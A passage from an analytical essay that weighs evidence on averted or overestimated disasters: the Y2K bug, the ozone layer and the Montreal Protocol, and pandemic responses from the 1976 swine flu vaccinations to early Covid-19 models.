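- a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities;
- a 60% chance of indirect disruption from business failures abroad;
- a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

He meant the 5% only as an order of magnitude. The outcome he had rated at 20% occurred, so he was too pessimistic, though he had hardly predicted disaster.

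As the date approached, some officials worried more about panic than about computer failures. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Anderson describes a medical practice with more than forty patients who would die without insulin, which began raising most of its vulnerable patients' prescriptions from 30 days' supply to 90. If every practice had taken this precaution, supplies would soon have run out, causing the harm it was meant to prevent.

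### What tests caught and what broke

In 1997 Chrysler turned the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks could no longer supply payroll data. The following year a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test on its reactor's computers, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's exploration arm told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified the whole programme. All these cases come from Thomas, who says that engineers found and corrected thousands more.

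These cases are the best evidence that the fault was real, but they show less about how much damage it would have done. The Swedish computers stopped the reactor, which is expensive but safe. Quiggin points out that designers often make equipment fail safely, as with level-crossing gates that drop when the power goes off. The cases are also a selection, because people talk about the equipment that failed and not the equipment that worked. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that run its machinery. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those handled 2000 wrongly. Kraft treated every controller as critical because an undercooked batch could make people ill, so even three faults mattered.

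Some failures came before 2000. An insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals made by Racal and supplied by HSBC began rejecting valid cards across Britain. The terminals looked four working days ahead when they processed a sale, so they had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

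After midnight on 1 January, the Pentagon could not process any data from a group of intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it received only a small amount. A faulty Y2K repair caused the breakdown, so the case is evidence that repairs carried their own risks, but not of what would have happened without them. The telephone company Ameritech also introduced errors when it updated its software for Y2K, and Milwaukee's directory had so many that the company had to reprint the government listings.

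The most serious documented harm was in Britain. Nine hospitals used a system called PathLAN to help estimate the chance that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. It had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated the women's dates of birth, and more than 150 of them received wrong results. Women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition. This was the kind of error that ephektikoi describes, in which the machine shows no sign of a fault.

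The Senate committee listed hundreds of other incidents, most of them small. For example, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, a court in Korea dated summonses 1900, and a boiler pump failed in the Russian far east, leaving 8,900 people without heating. The committee could not verify each report or confirm that Y2K was the cause. Other lists may also be unreliable. Thomas's includes fifteen reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. In those countries the committee recorded lesser faults and a 45% cut in output at one Ukrainian plant, but no shutdowns.

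### The case that most of it was unnecessary

By 6 January, less than a week after the rollover, Rankin (2000) was already responding in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* to people who said the bug had never existed and called it a conspiracy by computer consultants. Quiggin makes the better argument that most of the spending was wasted, though he accepts that the fault existed and that repairs prevented some minor problems.

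Italy did little to prepare for Y2K. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. The British campaign group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries. But by the time midnight approached New York, Europe had clearly avoided major problems. Small firms and schools that had done nothing to prepare reopened in January with few or no problems.

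Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired the few critical systems that must run without a break and otherwise followed a policy of "fix on failure", as they do with most software bugs. His best evidence comes from the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which ran the American effort. To defend its record, the council cited surveys in which over 70% of companies said they had experienced Y2K glitches before 1 January 2000. The public had heard about almost none of them. The figure shows that the fault was widespread, as the council said, but it also shows that firms could usually fix it without much trouble.

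Quiggin also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, he reasons, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. But many of the systems that got through 1999 had already been repaired, and a count of zero is compatible with a risk well above zero. Quiggin adds that earlier leap years must have produced many date errors, all too minor to report. Thomas's lecture gives a counterexample. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, could not handle the result, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Its sister plant ran the same software and avoided the failure only because someone warned its staff in time.

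Three weeks before 1 January 2000, Anderson had already reached much the same view as Quiggin, so he was not relying on hindsight. He had surveyed Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges treat patients, run particle accelerators and feed students. Most systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones were PCs that needed someone to reset the date by hand in January, and others would print a wrong date that nobody used. Some would have failed, including several radiation counters and a few door-entry and alarm systems, and the university replaced them. But if the electronic door system had failed, staff could have fitted an ordinary lock in half an hour. He found no bug that would have had a serious effect if the university had ignored it until January. He also found that some departments were opportunistic, asking for new PCs where others planned to reset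 the date on the same model. One asked for a microwave oven for its staffroom.

Quiggin argues that many organisations paid for so much unnecessary work because blame fell unevenly. Managers who waited would gain little if nothing broke and could lose a career or a lawsuit if something did, a risk they could avoid by repairing everything, since the repairs would then seem to have worked if nothing broke. He thinks this also explains why the alarm was strongest in English-speaking countries, where people are more willing to sue over negligence. His explanation fits the behaviour of audit firms, which by 1997 were warning clients that they might not approve the accounts of companies with uncertified systems.

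The same incentives persisted after 1 January 2000. Australia's only official report on its A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. In a blog post 25 years later, also called *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question. *A precautionary tale*, a 2002 paper in the journal *Futures*, had already reported how little people discussed the spending. Those who did usually said that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side".

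### Whether the repairs reached the countries that did less

While gathering information in the late 1990s, Anderson noticed that big British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, which used similar equipment, did nothing. He reasoned that "they could not both be right". Either consultants were fleecing British industry or several countries were heading for severe disruption. No severe disruption came, but that supports the first explanation only if those countries were still unprotected at midnight on 31 December 1999, and by then most of them had done something.

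About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998. John Koskinen, who ran the American effort, said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended in June 1999, and nearly all had begun serious work on their critical systems. Some of the late work only postponed the fault. The Senate committee found that many countries and organisations had set their computers' clocks back.

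Italy's spending was not trivial either. Thomas quotes IDC figures for 1999 of $34 billion for the United States and $2.5 billion for Italy. That is about $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, using lines as a rough measure of how much technology each country had. Comparing only 1999 makes a country that started late look closer to the United States than it was, since IDC put total American spending at $134 billion, about four times the 1999 figure. Even so, a country that spent $2.5 billion in a year on its critical systems was roughly following Quiggin's own advice. Its quiet new year is evidence that a cheaper repair programme could work, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one.

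Latecomers also benefited from other people's work. Software companies that corrected a product for American customers could sell or send the same version to Italians. Multinationals repaired their foreign plants and pressed local suppliers to follow. Anderson's survey shows the same effect at Cambridge University, where the most expensive affected equipment, including magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without new software. The manufacturers supplied it in time, probably because customers would otherwise have sued. Anderson excludes these systems when he concludes that the university would have been little worse off if it had done nothing. That is a fair judgment of the university's own efforts, but it also shows that a small organisation could safely do little because its suppliers had done much of the repair work.

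Quiggin raises two objections to the free-riding explanation. First, he says free-riding cannot explain why so little went wrong if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the official account claimed. This is a good objection to the official account, but shared tools and corrected versions could protect old business software wherever it ran, and the embedded chips turned out to need very little protection. Second, he asks why Australia did not wait as Italy did if free-riding worked so well. Perhaps it should have, but waiting would not have worked for every country. The late starters' cheap tools existed only because others had started early and paid for them.

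Another reply is that Italy, Russia and South Korea had less at stake. *Y2K* argues that they computerised later, on newer systems that already used four-digit years, while the United States, Britain and Canada had decades of old code. Quiggin calls the idea that a rich country like Italy was too backward to have the problem "absurd", and says the standard account implies the reverse, since less advanced countries should rely more on ageing mainframes. The two claims cannot both be true, and neither writer gives figures for the age of any country's software. The Senate committee admitted that people knew little about how far other countries had automated even their power and telephone networks.

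Some countries under-reported their Y2K failures. Thirty-two, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had set up with World Bank money, although reliable news services had reported plenty. Robert Bennett, the chairman of the Senate committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee's own list includes faults at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, problems in twenty small Italian towns, and malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. Many organisations had extra staff on duty that night or switched to manual operation, so they dealt with faults quickly. Embarrassment could hide a payroll failure, but not a national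 power cut or a failed bank. Under-reporting is therefore further evidence that the fault was real, but not that a catastrophe was likely. The French figure fits "fix on failure" fairly well.

### A real fault and an oversized response

Y2K was a real problem. Subtracting two-digit years gives wrong answers when the dates fall on either side of 2000, systems shut down in tests with the clock set forward, and an error in PathLAN, which nobody had properly repaired, harmed people. The evidence is strongest for the large, old systems that hold accounts and make payments. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before 2000, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. Senior managers rejected the warning, the boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune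 on the repair. Neither Anderson nor Quiggin names a large bank that left such software unrepaired and came through unharmed. Anderson's main remaining worry in December 1999 was also about banks.

"Catastrophe averted" is also an overstatement. The Cooperation Center claimed only that an untreated bug would have "significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world", which is plausible and well short of collapse. Thomas himself says the outcome was so much milder than people had feared partly because the danger had been exaggerated, and partly because systems depended on each other less than engineers had thought, so one failure seldom set off the next. The Senate committee subtitled its report "Crisis Averted" and judged that the spending was justified, but it relied on evidence from 1998 and early 1999, when the projected failure rate for chips was at least 2,000 times the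 later one. The spending could have been reasonable on that evidence and still have turned out to be too high.

Some of the spending was therefore probably unnecessary, especially on small firms, ordinary PCs and devices that barely used dates. Nobody can say how much, because the surviving estimates do not separate old payment systems from office computers, or repairs from early upgrades. Quiggin's "most" is also a judgment. His remedy of waiting for a failure works only when people notice it at once and can undo the harm, as with a jammed ticket machine or a door that will not open. In the PathLAN case, the women with the wrong test results had no warning that anything needed fixing.

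## The ozone layer: a disaster avoided that can be calculated

People arguing about Y2K often cite Italy, South Korea and other countries that did less to prepare. No such comparison is possible for the ozone layer, because a gas released in one country spreads through the whole atmosphere within a few years. Scientists have instead calculated what would have happened if nobody had acted, and they can be much surer of some parts of the answer than of others.

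### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, partly because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they don't break down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine.

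In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this chlorine would attack ozone. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can attack another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

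The loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that in winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Chlorine compounds that would not otherwise destroy ozone react on the cloud particles, and when the sun returns in spring, it frees their chlorine all at once.

Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Models in the early 1980s included only reactions between gases and projected an eventual ozone loss of a few per cent. Then in 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the spring ozone layer above their station at Halley had thinned by about a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors. According to AAPG, the American petroleum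 geologists' association, Susan Solomon led expeditions in 1986 and 1987 that established the role of polar stratospheric clouds in the loss. The ozone forecasters had underestimated the damage, unlike the Y2K consultants, who greatly overestimated how many chips would fail.

### A treaty that tightened

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while a research aircraft was still collecting the measurements that would firmly tie the ozone hole to chlorine. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and it gave poorer countries ten more years. Under those rules alone, chlorine would have kept building up.

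In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010. The treaty makes it fairly easy to speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list, because members need only an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new ratification. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty for the United Nations, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

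### Simulating the world without the treaty

Researchers call the calculation a "world avoided" simulation. They start with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, moves gases between them with the winds, and applies reaction rates measured in the laboratory. They run it with actual emissions and compare the result with ozone readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. If the two agree well enough, they run it again with the emissions they think would have occurred without the treaty. The difference between the runs is their estimate of what the treaty prevented.

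In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s. In their simulation, the world had lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065 compared with 1980. The Antarctic hole lasted all year, a similar hole formed over the Arctic, and the sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in five minutes. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058, because the air there had become cold enough for the kind of ozone-destroying reactions that now occur over Antarctica.

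The assumed growth rate of 3% a year matters a great deal over such a long period. At 3%, a quantity grows about tenfold from 1987 to 2065, while at 1% it only about doubles. The simulation also assumes that nobody responds as sunburn gets worse every summer. Governments would surely have acted before 2065, so the benefit of acting in 1987 instead of, say, 2005 must be smaller than the simulated loss of two thirds of the ozone. It would still be considerable, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and a later ban would not remove those already released.

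The model also has gaps. In *It's official*, an all-geo blog post on the paper, a reviewer noted that the extra CFCs are strong greenhouse gases but do not warm the model's seas, and that the effect of the extra ultraviolet light on the chemistry of the lower atmosphere is uncertain. He still thought the conclusion was clear.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, looked at a much shorter period and found large benefits by 2013. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger. Ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live, would have more than doubled, to about 15%. In the cold winter of 2011 a deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic, with less than 120 Dobson units of ozone. (A hundred Dobson units is a layer one millimetre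 thick, if all the ozone overhead were squeezed down to surface pressure. The lowest reading that NOAA took at the South Pole in 2026 was 105.)

These figures depend less on guesses about emissions, because emissions growing even 3% a year would only about double between 1987 and 2013. They depend instead on the weather assumed. The calculation of the Arctic hole, for instance, uses the weather of 2011, although a large loss of ozone would itself have cooled the stratosphere and changed its winds.

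Estimates of the effect on health need further assumptions. Arjan van Dijk, Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 2013 that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, 14% of the total that would otherwise occur. They had to assume how much each extra dose of ultraviolet light raises the risk, and how much time people would spend in the sun. The estimate is too high if, without the treaty, people would have covered up more as they burned faster.

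Cancer registers alone could not have shown this benefit. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol and Human Health* (2015) attributes the health gain mainly to avoiding large increases in ultraviolet radiation, so dermatologists would have seen no drop in skin cancer cases after 1987. In many countries cases rose, partly because people were living longer and sunbathing more.

### Recovery and the weather

Some ozone disappeared before the treaty could take effect, and it is slowly returning. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

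Over a year or two, the weather easily hides a change this gradual. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the ranking cited in WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the polar vortex was unusually large, though the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed. Someone who looked at only one of those years could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved or that the treaty was failing.

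Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, told NOAA that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The hole's average area was 9.6 million square miles, so it could have been roughly 10% to 20% larger. This claim is much smaller than the one about 2065, and safer, because it uses a measured concentration and needs no assumption about how industry would have grown.

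Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, separated the treaty's effect from the weather with a method that climate scientists use to identify the causes of warming. Falling levels of CFCs, rising greenhouse gases and natural variation each affect ozone in a different pattern across heights and months. The team simulated these patterns and compared them with the observed one. They found that the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals was the main cause of the recovery and, with 95% confidence, that natural variation alone was unlikely to have produced it. Solomon told MIT News that earlier evidence of healing had been largely qualitative. The 95% figure depends on how well the models represent natural variation, because the satellite record is too short to show its full range.

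The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stay in place. Press reports on the 2026 hole, such as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), put the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's page on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

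Scientists can establish that people averted this harm, but they needed both to understand the mechanism and to measure the hazard. In 1984 chemists thought they understood the mechanism, but readings from Halley revealed what they had missed. Measurements alone could describe only the atmosphere that had the treaty. Engineers understood the Y2K fault well, but nobody measured how many faulty systems remained on 31 December 1999 or how much damage they could have done. The ozone estimates are weakest where either the understanding or the measurements are missing, as in the guesses about industry's growth to 2065 and who would have worn a hat.

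### Why support lasted

Success does not always undermine support, since governments have not lost interest in ozone. Every country has ratified the treaty, and in 2016 its members extended it. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well. Several features probably helped, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

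The treaty stopped the harm from growing but did not end it. The ozone hole still opens every spring, and scientists publish its size, so officials have a number to watch. Standing panels of scientists also report to them every four years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 assessment begins with a discussion paper in 2024 and includes two rounds of outside review.

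Chemical companies could sell related gases in place of CFCs, first HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then HFCs, which do none. A worldwide ban also meant that companies that switched would not have to compete with rivals still selling cheaper CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had resisted controls for years, but by 1986 it favoured international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

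Members could also check each other's reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had risen, although countries had reported almost no production for years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese factories using the gas to make foam, and in 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Without the monitoring stations, the reported figures would have suggested that the phase-out had fully succeeded.

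The 2016 extension, the Kigali Amendment, addresses a problem that the remedy created. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. The amendment commits countries to cut HFC use by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

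However, members cut the fund's budget at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026. They gave it $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Estimates of what poorer countries needed ran from $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. KT Press attributes this range to the Environmental Investigation Agency, while allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) attributes it to the treaty's own technical panel. The Ozone Secretariat considers the agreed sum adequate. Before the meeting, allAfrica reported worries about tight national and international budgets, which seem a likelier cause of the cut than a belief that the danger had passed.

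Monitoring may matter more than money. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report, and the same happened with CFC-11. At Kigali, the members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

### The claim that the hole was invented

Some people concluded that there had never been a danger. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh reminded his Twitter followers of the years of panic over the ozone hole and said that everyone had then suddenly stopped talking about it. He was treating a lack of news as evidence about the atmosphere. The hole still covered more than twice the area of the United States in the spring of 2026, but it had stopped getting worse, which made it less newsworthy.

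An older argument is that ozone was disappearing from natural causes. In a 1992 book the radio host Rush Limbaugh claimed that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had released far more ozone-destroying chemicals than all the CFCs ever made. But volcanoes emit chlorine mainly as hydrogen chloride, which, unlike CFCs, dissolves in water, so rain washes most of it out before it reaches the stratosphere. A volcanic source also would not explain why chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined as factories stopped making CFCs. However, AAPG reports that a 2016 study led by Solomon found that eruptions had at times interrupted the healing of the hole.

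Such claims have done the treaty no obvious harm. Walsh's followers may believe the hole was a scare, but the people who decide the treaty's future get a measurement every spring and an assessment every four years. The public also had very little to give up. Most people took part by buying a refrigerator with a different gas in it, which they could do without believing in the ozone hole.

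## Pandemic preparedness and how people judge disasters that did not happen

Governments kept backing the ozone treaty after it worked, partly because scientists could show them the hole every spring. People who prepare for epidemics have no comparable evidence to show in a quiet year. Epidemics are therefore a good test of the last two premises of the argument about AI, which are that observers take a quiet period as proof there was no danger, and that support for precautions falls as a result.

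### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, a US Army training centre in New Jersey. One man refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and several others had a swine flu virus similar to the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918. Tests showed that more than 200 recruits had caught it, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it. Many specialists also believed that a flu pandemic came about every eleven years and that the next was nearly due.

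*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the government's response at the request of the next administration's health secretary. A scientist named Stallones told Neustadt and Fineberg that the reasoning at a key advisory meeting in March came down to a table with four cells, which combined a pandemic or no pandemic with a vaccination programme or no programme. Public health would suffer avoidable harm in only one cell, where there was a pandemic and no programme. The table favours almost any precaution because it leaves out harm that the precaution itself might do.

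The CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed and announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Vaccination began on 1 October. It reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), an insiders' defence of the effort.

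By then the public had reasons to be suspicious. Manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects, and three elderly people had died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, apparently by coincidence. Then doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. The vaccine had multiplied the risk of the syndrome by about 7.6, or about ten extra cases per million people vaccinated, according to figures in *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, a later Italian study. That comes to about 450 cases among the 45 million people vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated about one death per two million vaccinations, or a little over 20 in total.

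Nobody had found swine flu spreading outside Fort Dix. The vaccine does not explain this, because the virus had already failed to spread between February and October, before the programme began. "Overreaction" is therefore a better description than "prevention paradox", although it fits some of the decisions better than others. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg don't object to making the vaccine. That decision was urgent, since manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed. Deciding to inject everyone was not urgent, but Sencer's memo put both decisions under one deadline. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred to stockpile the vaccine and start mass vaccination only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

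Sencer and Millar reply that flu might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Some sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months if swine flu had reappeared. That seems optimistic, since the programme had months to prepare and reached only about a fifth of Americans in ten weeks, though people would presumably have come forward faster during an epidemic. Sencer and Millar also hold that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They had a personal stake in this judgment, because the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had dismissed Sencer over the affair.

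The unnecessary campaign, which killed people, hurt the CDC's reputation more than the cause of flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg found that officials, doctors and journalists who had followed the programme closely remembered it as a "fiasco". They predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. The effect on the general public seemed small, though they admitted that nobody had good information about it. Califano resumed vaccinating people at high risk in February 1977, and a permanent federal programme for them, which flu specialists had wanted for years, soon looked likely.

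### The mild pandemic of 2009

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another flu virus partly of pig origin, H1N1. Many governments ordered enough vaccine for most of their people. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, far fewer than officials had feared.

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators separate from the European Union, adopted a critical report by the British MP Paul Flynn. He accused the WHO and national governments of wasting large sums and frightening people without justification, and complained that the WHO kept secret the names of the experts who advised it on the emergency. Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration.

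The WHO asked an outside committee to review its handling of the pandemic, and Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of 1976, chaired it. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. It agreed with critics that the secrecy about advisers had been a mistake and that the WHO had lacked a good way to describe how severe the pandemic was. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. This is compatible with Flynn's complaint, since a government can buy too much vaccine for a mild virus and still lack what it would need for a deadly one.

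The 2009 flu pandemic was mild mainly because the virus was mild and many older people already had some immunity. The timing of the vaccine suggests that this was not a case of successful prevention that people mistook for a scare. In the United States, the vaccine became available in October, when the main wave of infections was close to its peak. CDC researchers later estimated that it prevented between 200 and 500 deaths there, while about 12,000 Americans died.

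The critics also underestimated how many people the pandemic had killed. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues at the CDC and elsewhere estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died worldwide in the first year, at least eight times the number that laboratories had confirmed. Most of the dead were under 65. The pandemic had looked smaller because many victims died in places where nobody tested them.

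### Why the mask stocks ran down

After 2009 several governments let their emergency supplies shrink. In 2010 France had about a billion surgical masks and 600 million closer-fitting FFP2 masks. By early 2020 it had about 150 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks. The US government gave out about 85 million N95 masks, the US equivalent of FFP2, from its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. The stockpile held roughly 12 million when Covid-19 arrived.

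Complacency after the mild pandemic only partly explains why France did not renew its mask stocks. Critics had mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying too much, so her successors had little to gain politically by defending another large purchase. But the reasons French officials gave in 2011 were practical. They wanted to save on buying and storing masks, make employers responsible for protecting their own staff, and rely on Chinese factories for quick deliveries. Relying on those deliveries was a mistake about supply chains that someone who believed a severe pandemic was likely could also have made.

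In the United States, money and competing dangers seem to have mattered more. Extra funds had paid for many of the masks before 2009. Congress then tightened budgets, and the stockpile's managers spent what they had on medicines and vaccines for threats such as smallpox and anthrax, because nobody else would store those, while hospitals could ordinarily buy masks on the open market. No smallpox attack had ever happened, so if officials were cutting spending on dangers that had failed to materialise, they should have cut smallpox before flu.

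Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency had kept a store of medical equipment for decades and opened it in March 2020, when many neighbouring countries were short of masks. Finland had gone through the same mild pandemic in 2009 and the same quiet decade afterwards. But a levy on energy paid for its stockpile, so the agency did not have to compete with schools or hospitals for money in each annual budget. Finland also has a long border with Russia, which gives it another reason to store supplies, so the levy may not fully explain the stockpile.

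The lack of a recent emergency and tight budgets probably combined to delay spending on masks, since a finance ministry looking for savings will find it easiest to cut something that nobody has used lately. This is a weaker claim than the prevention paradox, because officials could have decided each year that the masks could wait another year without believing that the danger was imaginary.

### Covid-19 and the epidemic without restrictions

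In his April 2020 interview, Christian Drosten said that German critics of the restrictions could see their own hospitals coping but were not looking at Spain or New York. Such comparisons were unusually easy to make that spring, when television showed overcrowded hospitals in northern Italy every night. German polls at the time found that large majorities supported the restrictions, so the critics Drosten had in mind were a vocal minority.

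Six weeks later, Seth Flaxman and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London, estimated in *Nature* that government measures in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) by 4 May 2020.

The researchers used recorded deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus a few weeks earlier. From this they inferred the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Their model allowed this number to change only on the dates when governments introduced measures, such as closing schools, banning public events or ordering a lockdown. They largely assumed that each measure had the same effect in every country. To estimate what would have happened without the measures, they kept the reproduction number near its starting value of about 3.8 until the virus began to run out of people to infect. The resulting 3.1 million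 deaths are about 0.8% of the countries' combined population, which implies that the virus would have infected nearly everyone by early May.

This assumes that people whose neighbours were dying would have gone on meeting as usual. They would not have. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone records to follow visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020, comparing nearby places where different rules applied. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. Most people had already decided to stay away. (The study covers shopping in the United States, and people also catch viruses at home, at work and in church.)

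Other researchers questioned how the model estimated the effect of each measure. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues pointed out in *Nature* that many governments had introduced several measures within days of each other, which made their effects hard to separate. Infections also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown, and the model attributed most of that fall to a ban on public events, although it estimated that such bans had little effect elsewhere. Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues applied different versions of the Imperial model to 14 countries. In the original version, lockdown was the most effective measure. A version based on how much people moved around fitted the data better, and in it lockdown had little or no benefit because the reproduction number had usually dropped before lockdown began. This doesn't show that lockdowns were useless, since they are one reason people move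 around less.

These critics disputed how much governments had added to what people would have done anyway. The 3.1 million figure doesn't measure that, because it compares the actual spring with one in which neither governments nor citizens responded. None of the critics showed that the epidemic would have been mild if nobody had changed their behaviour.

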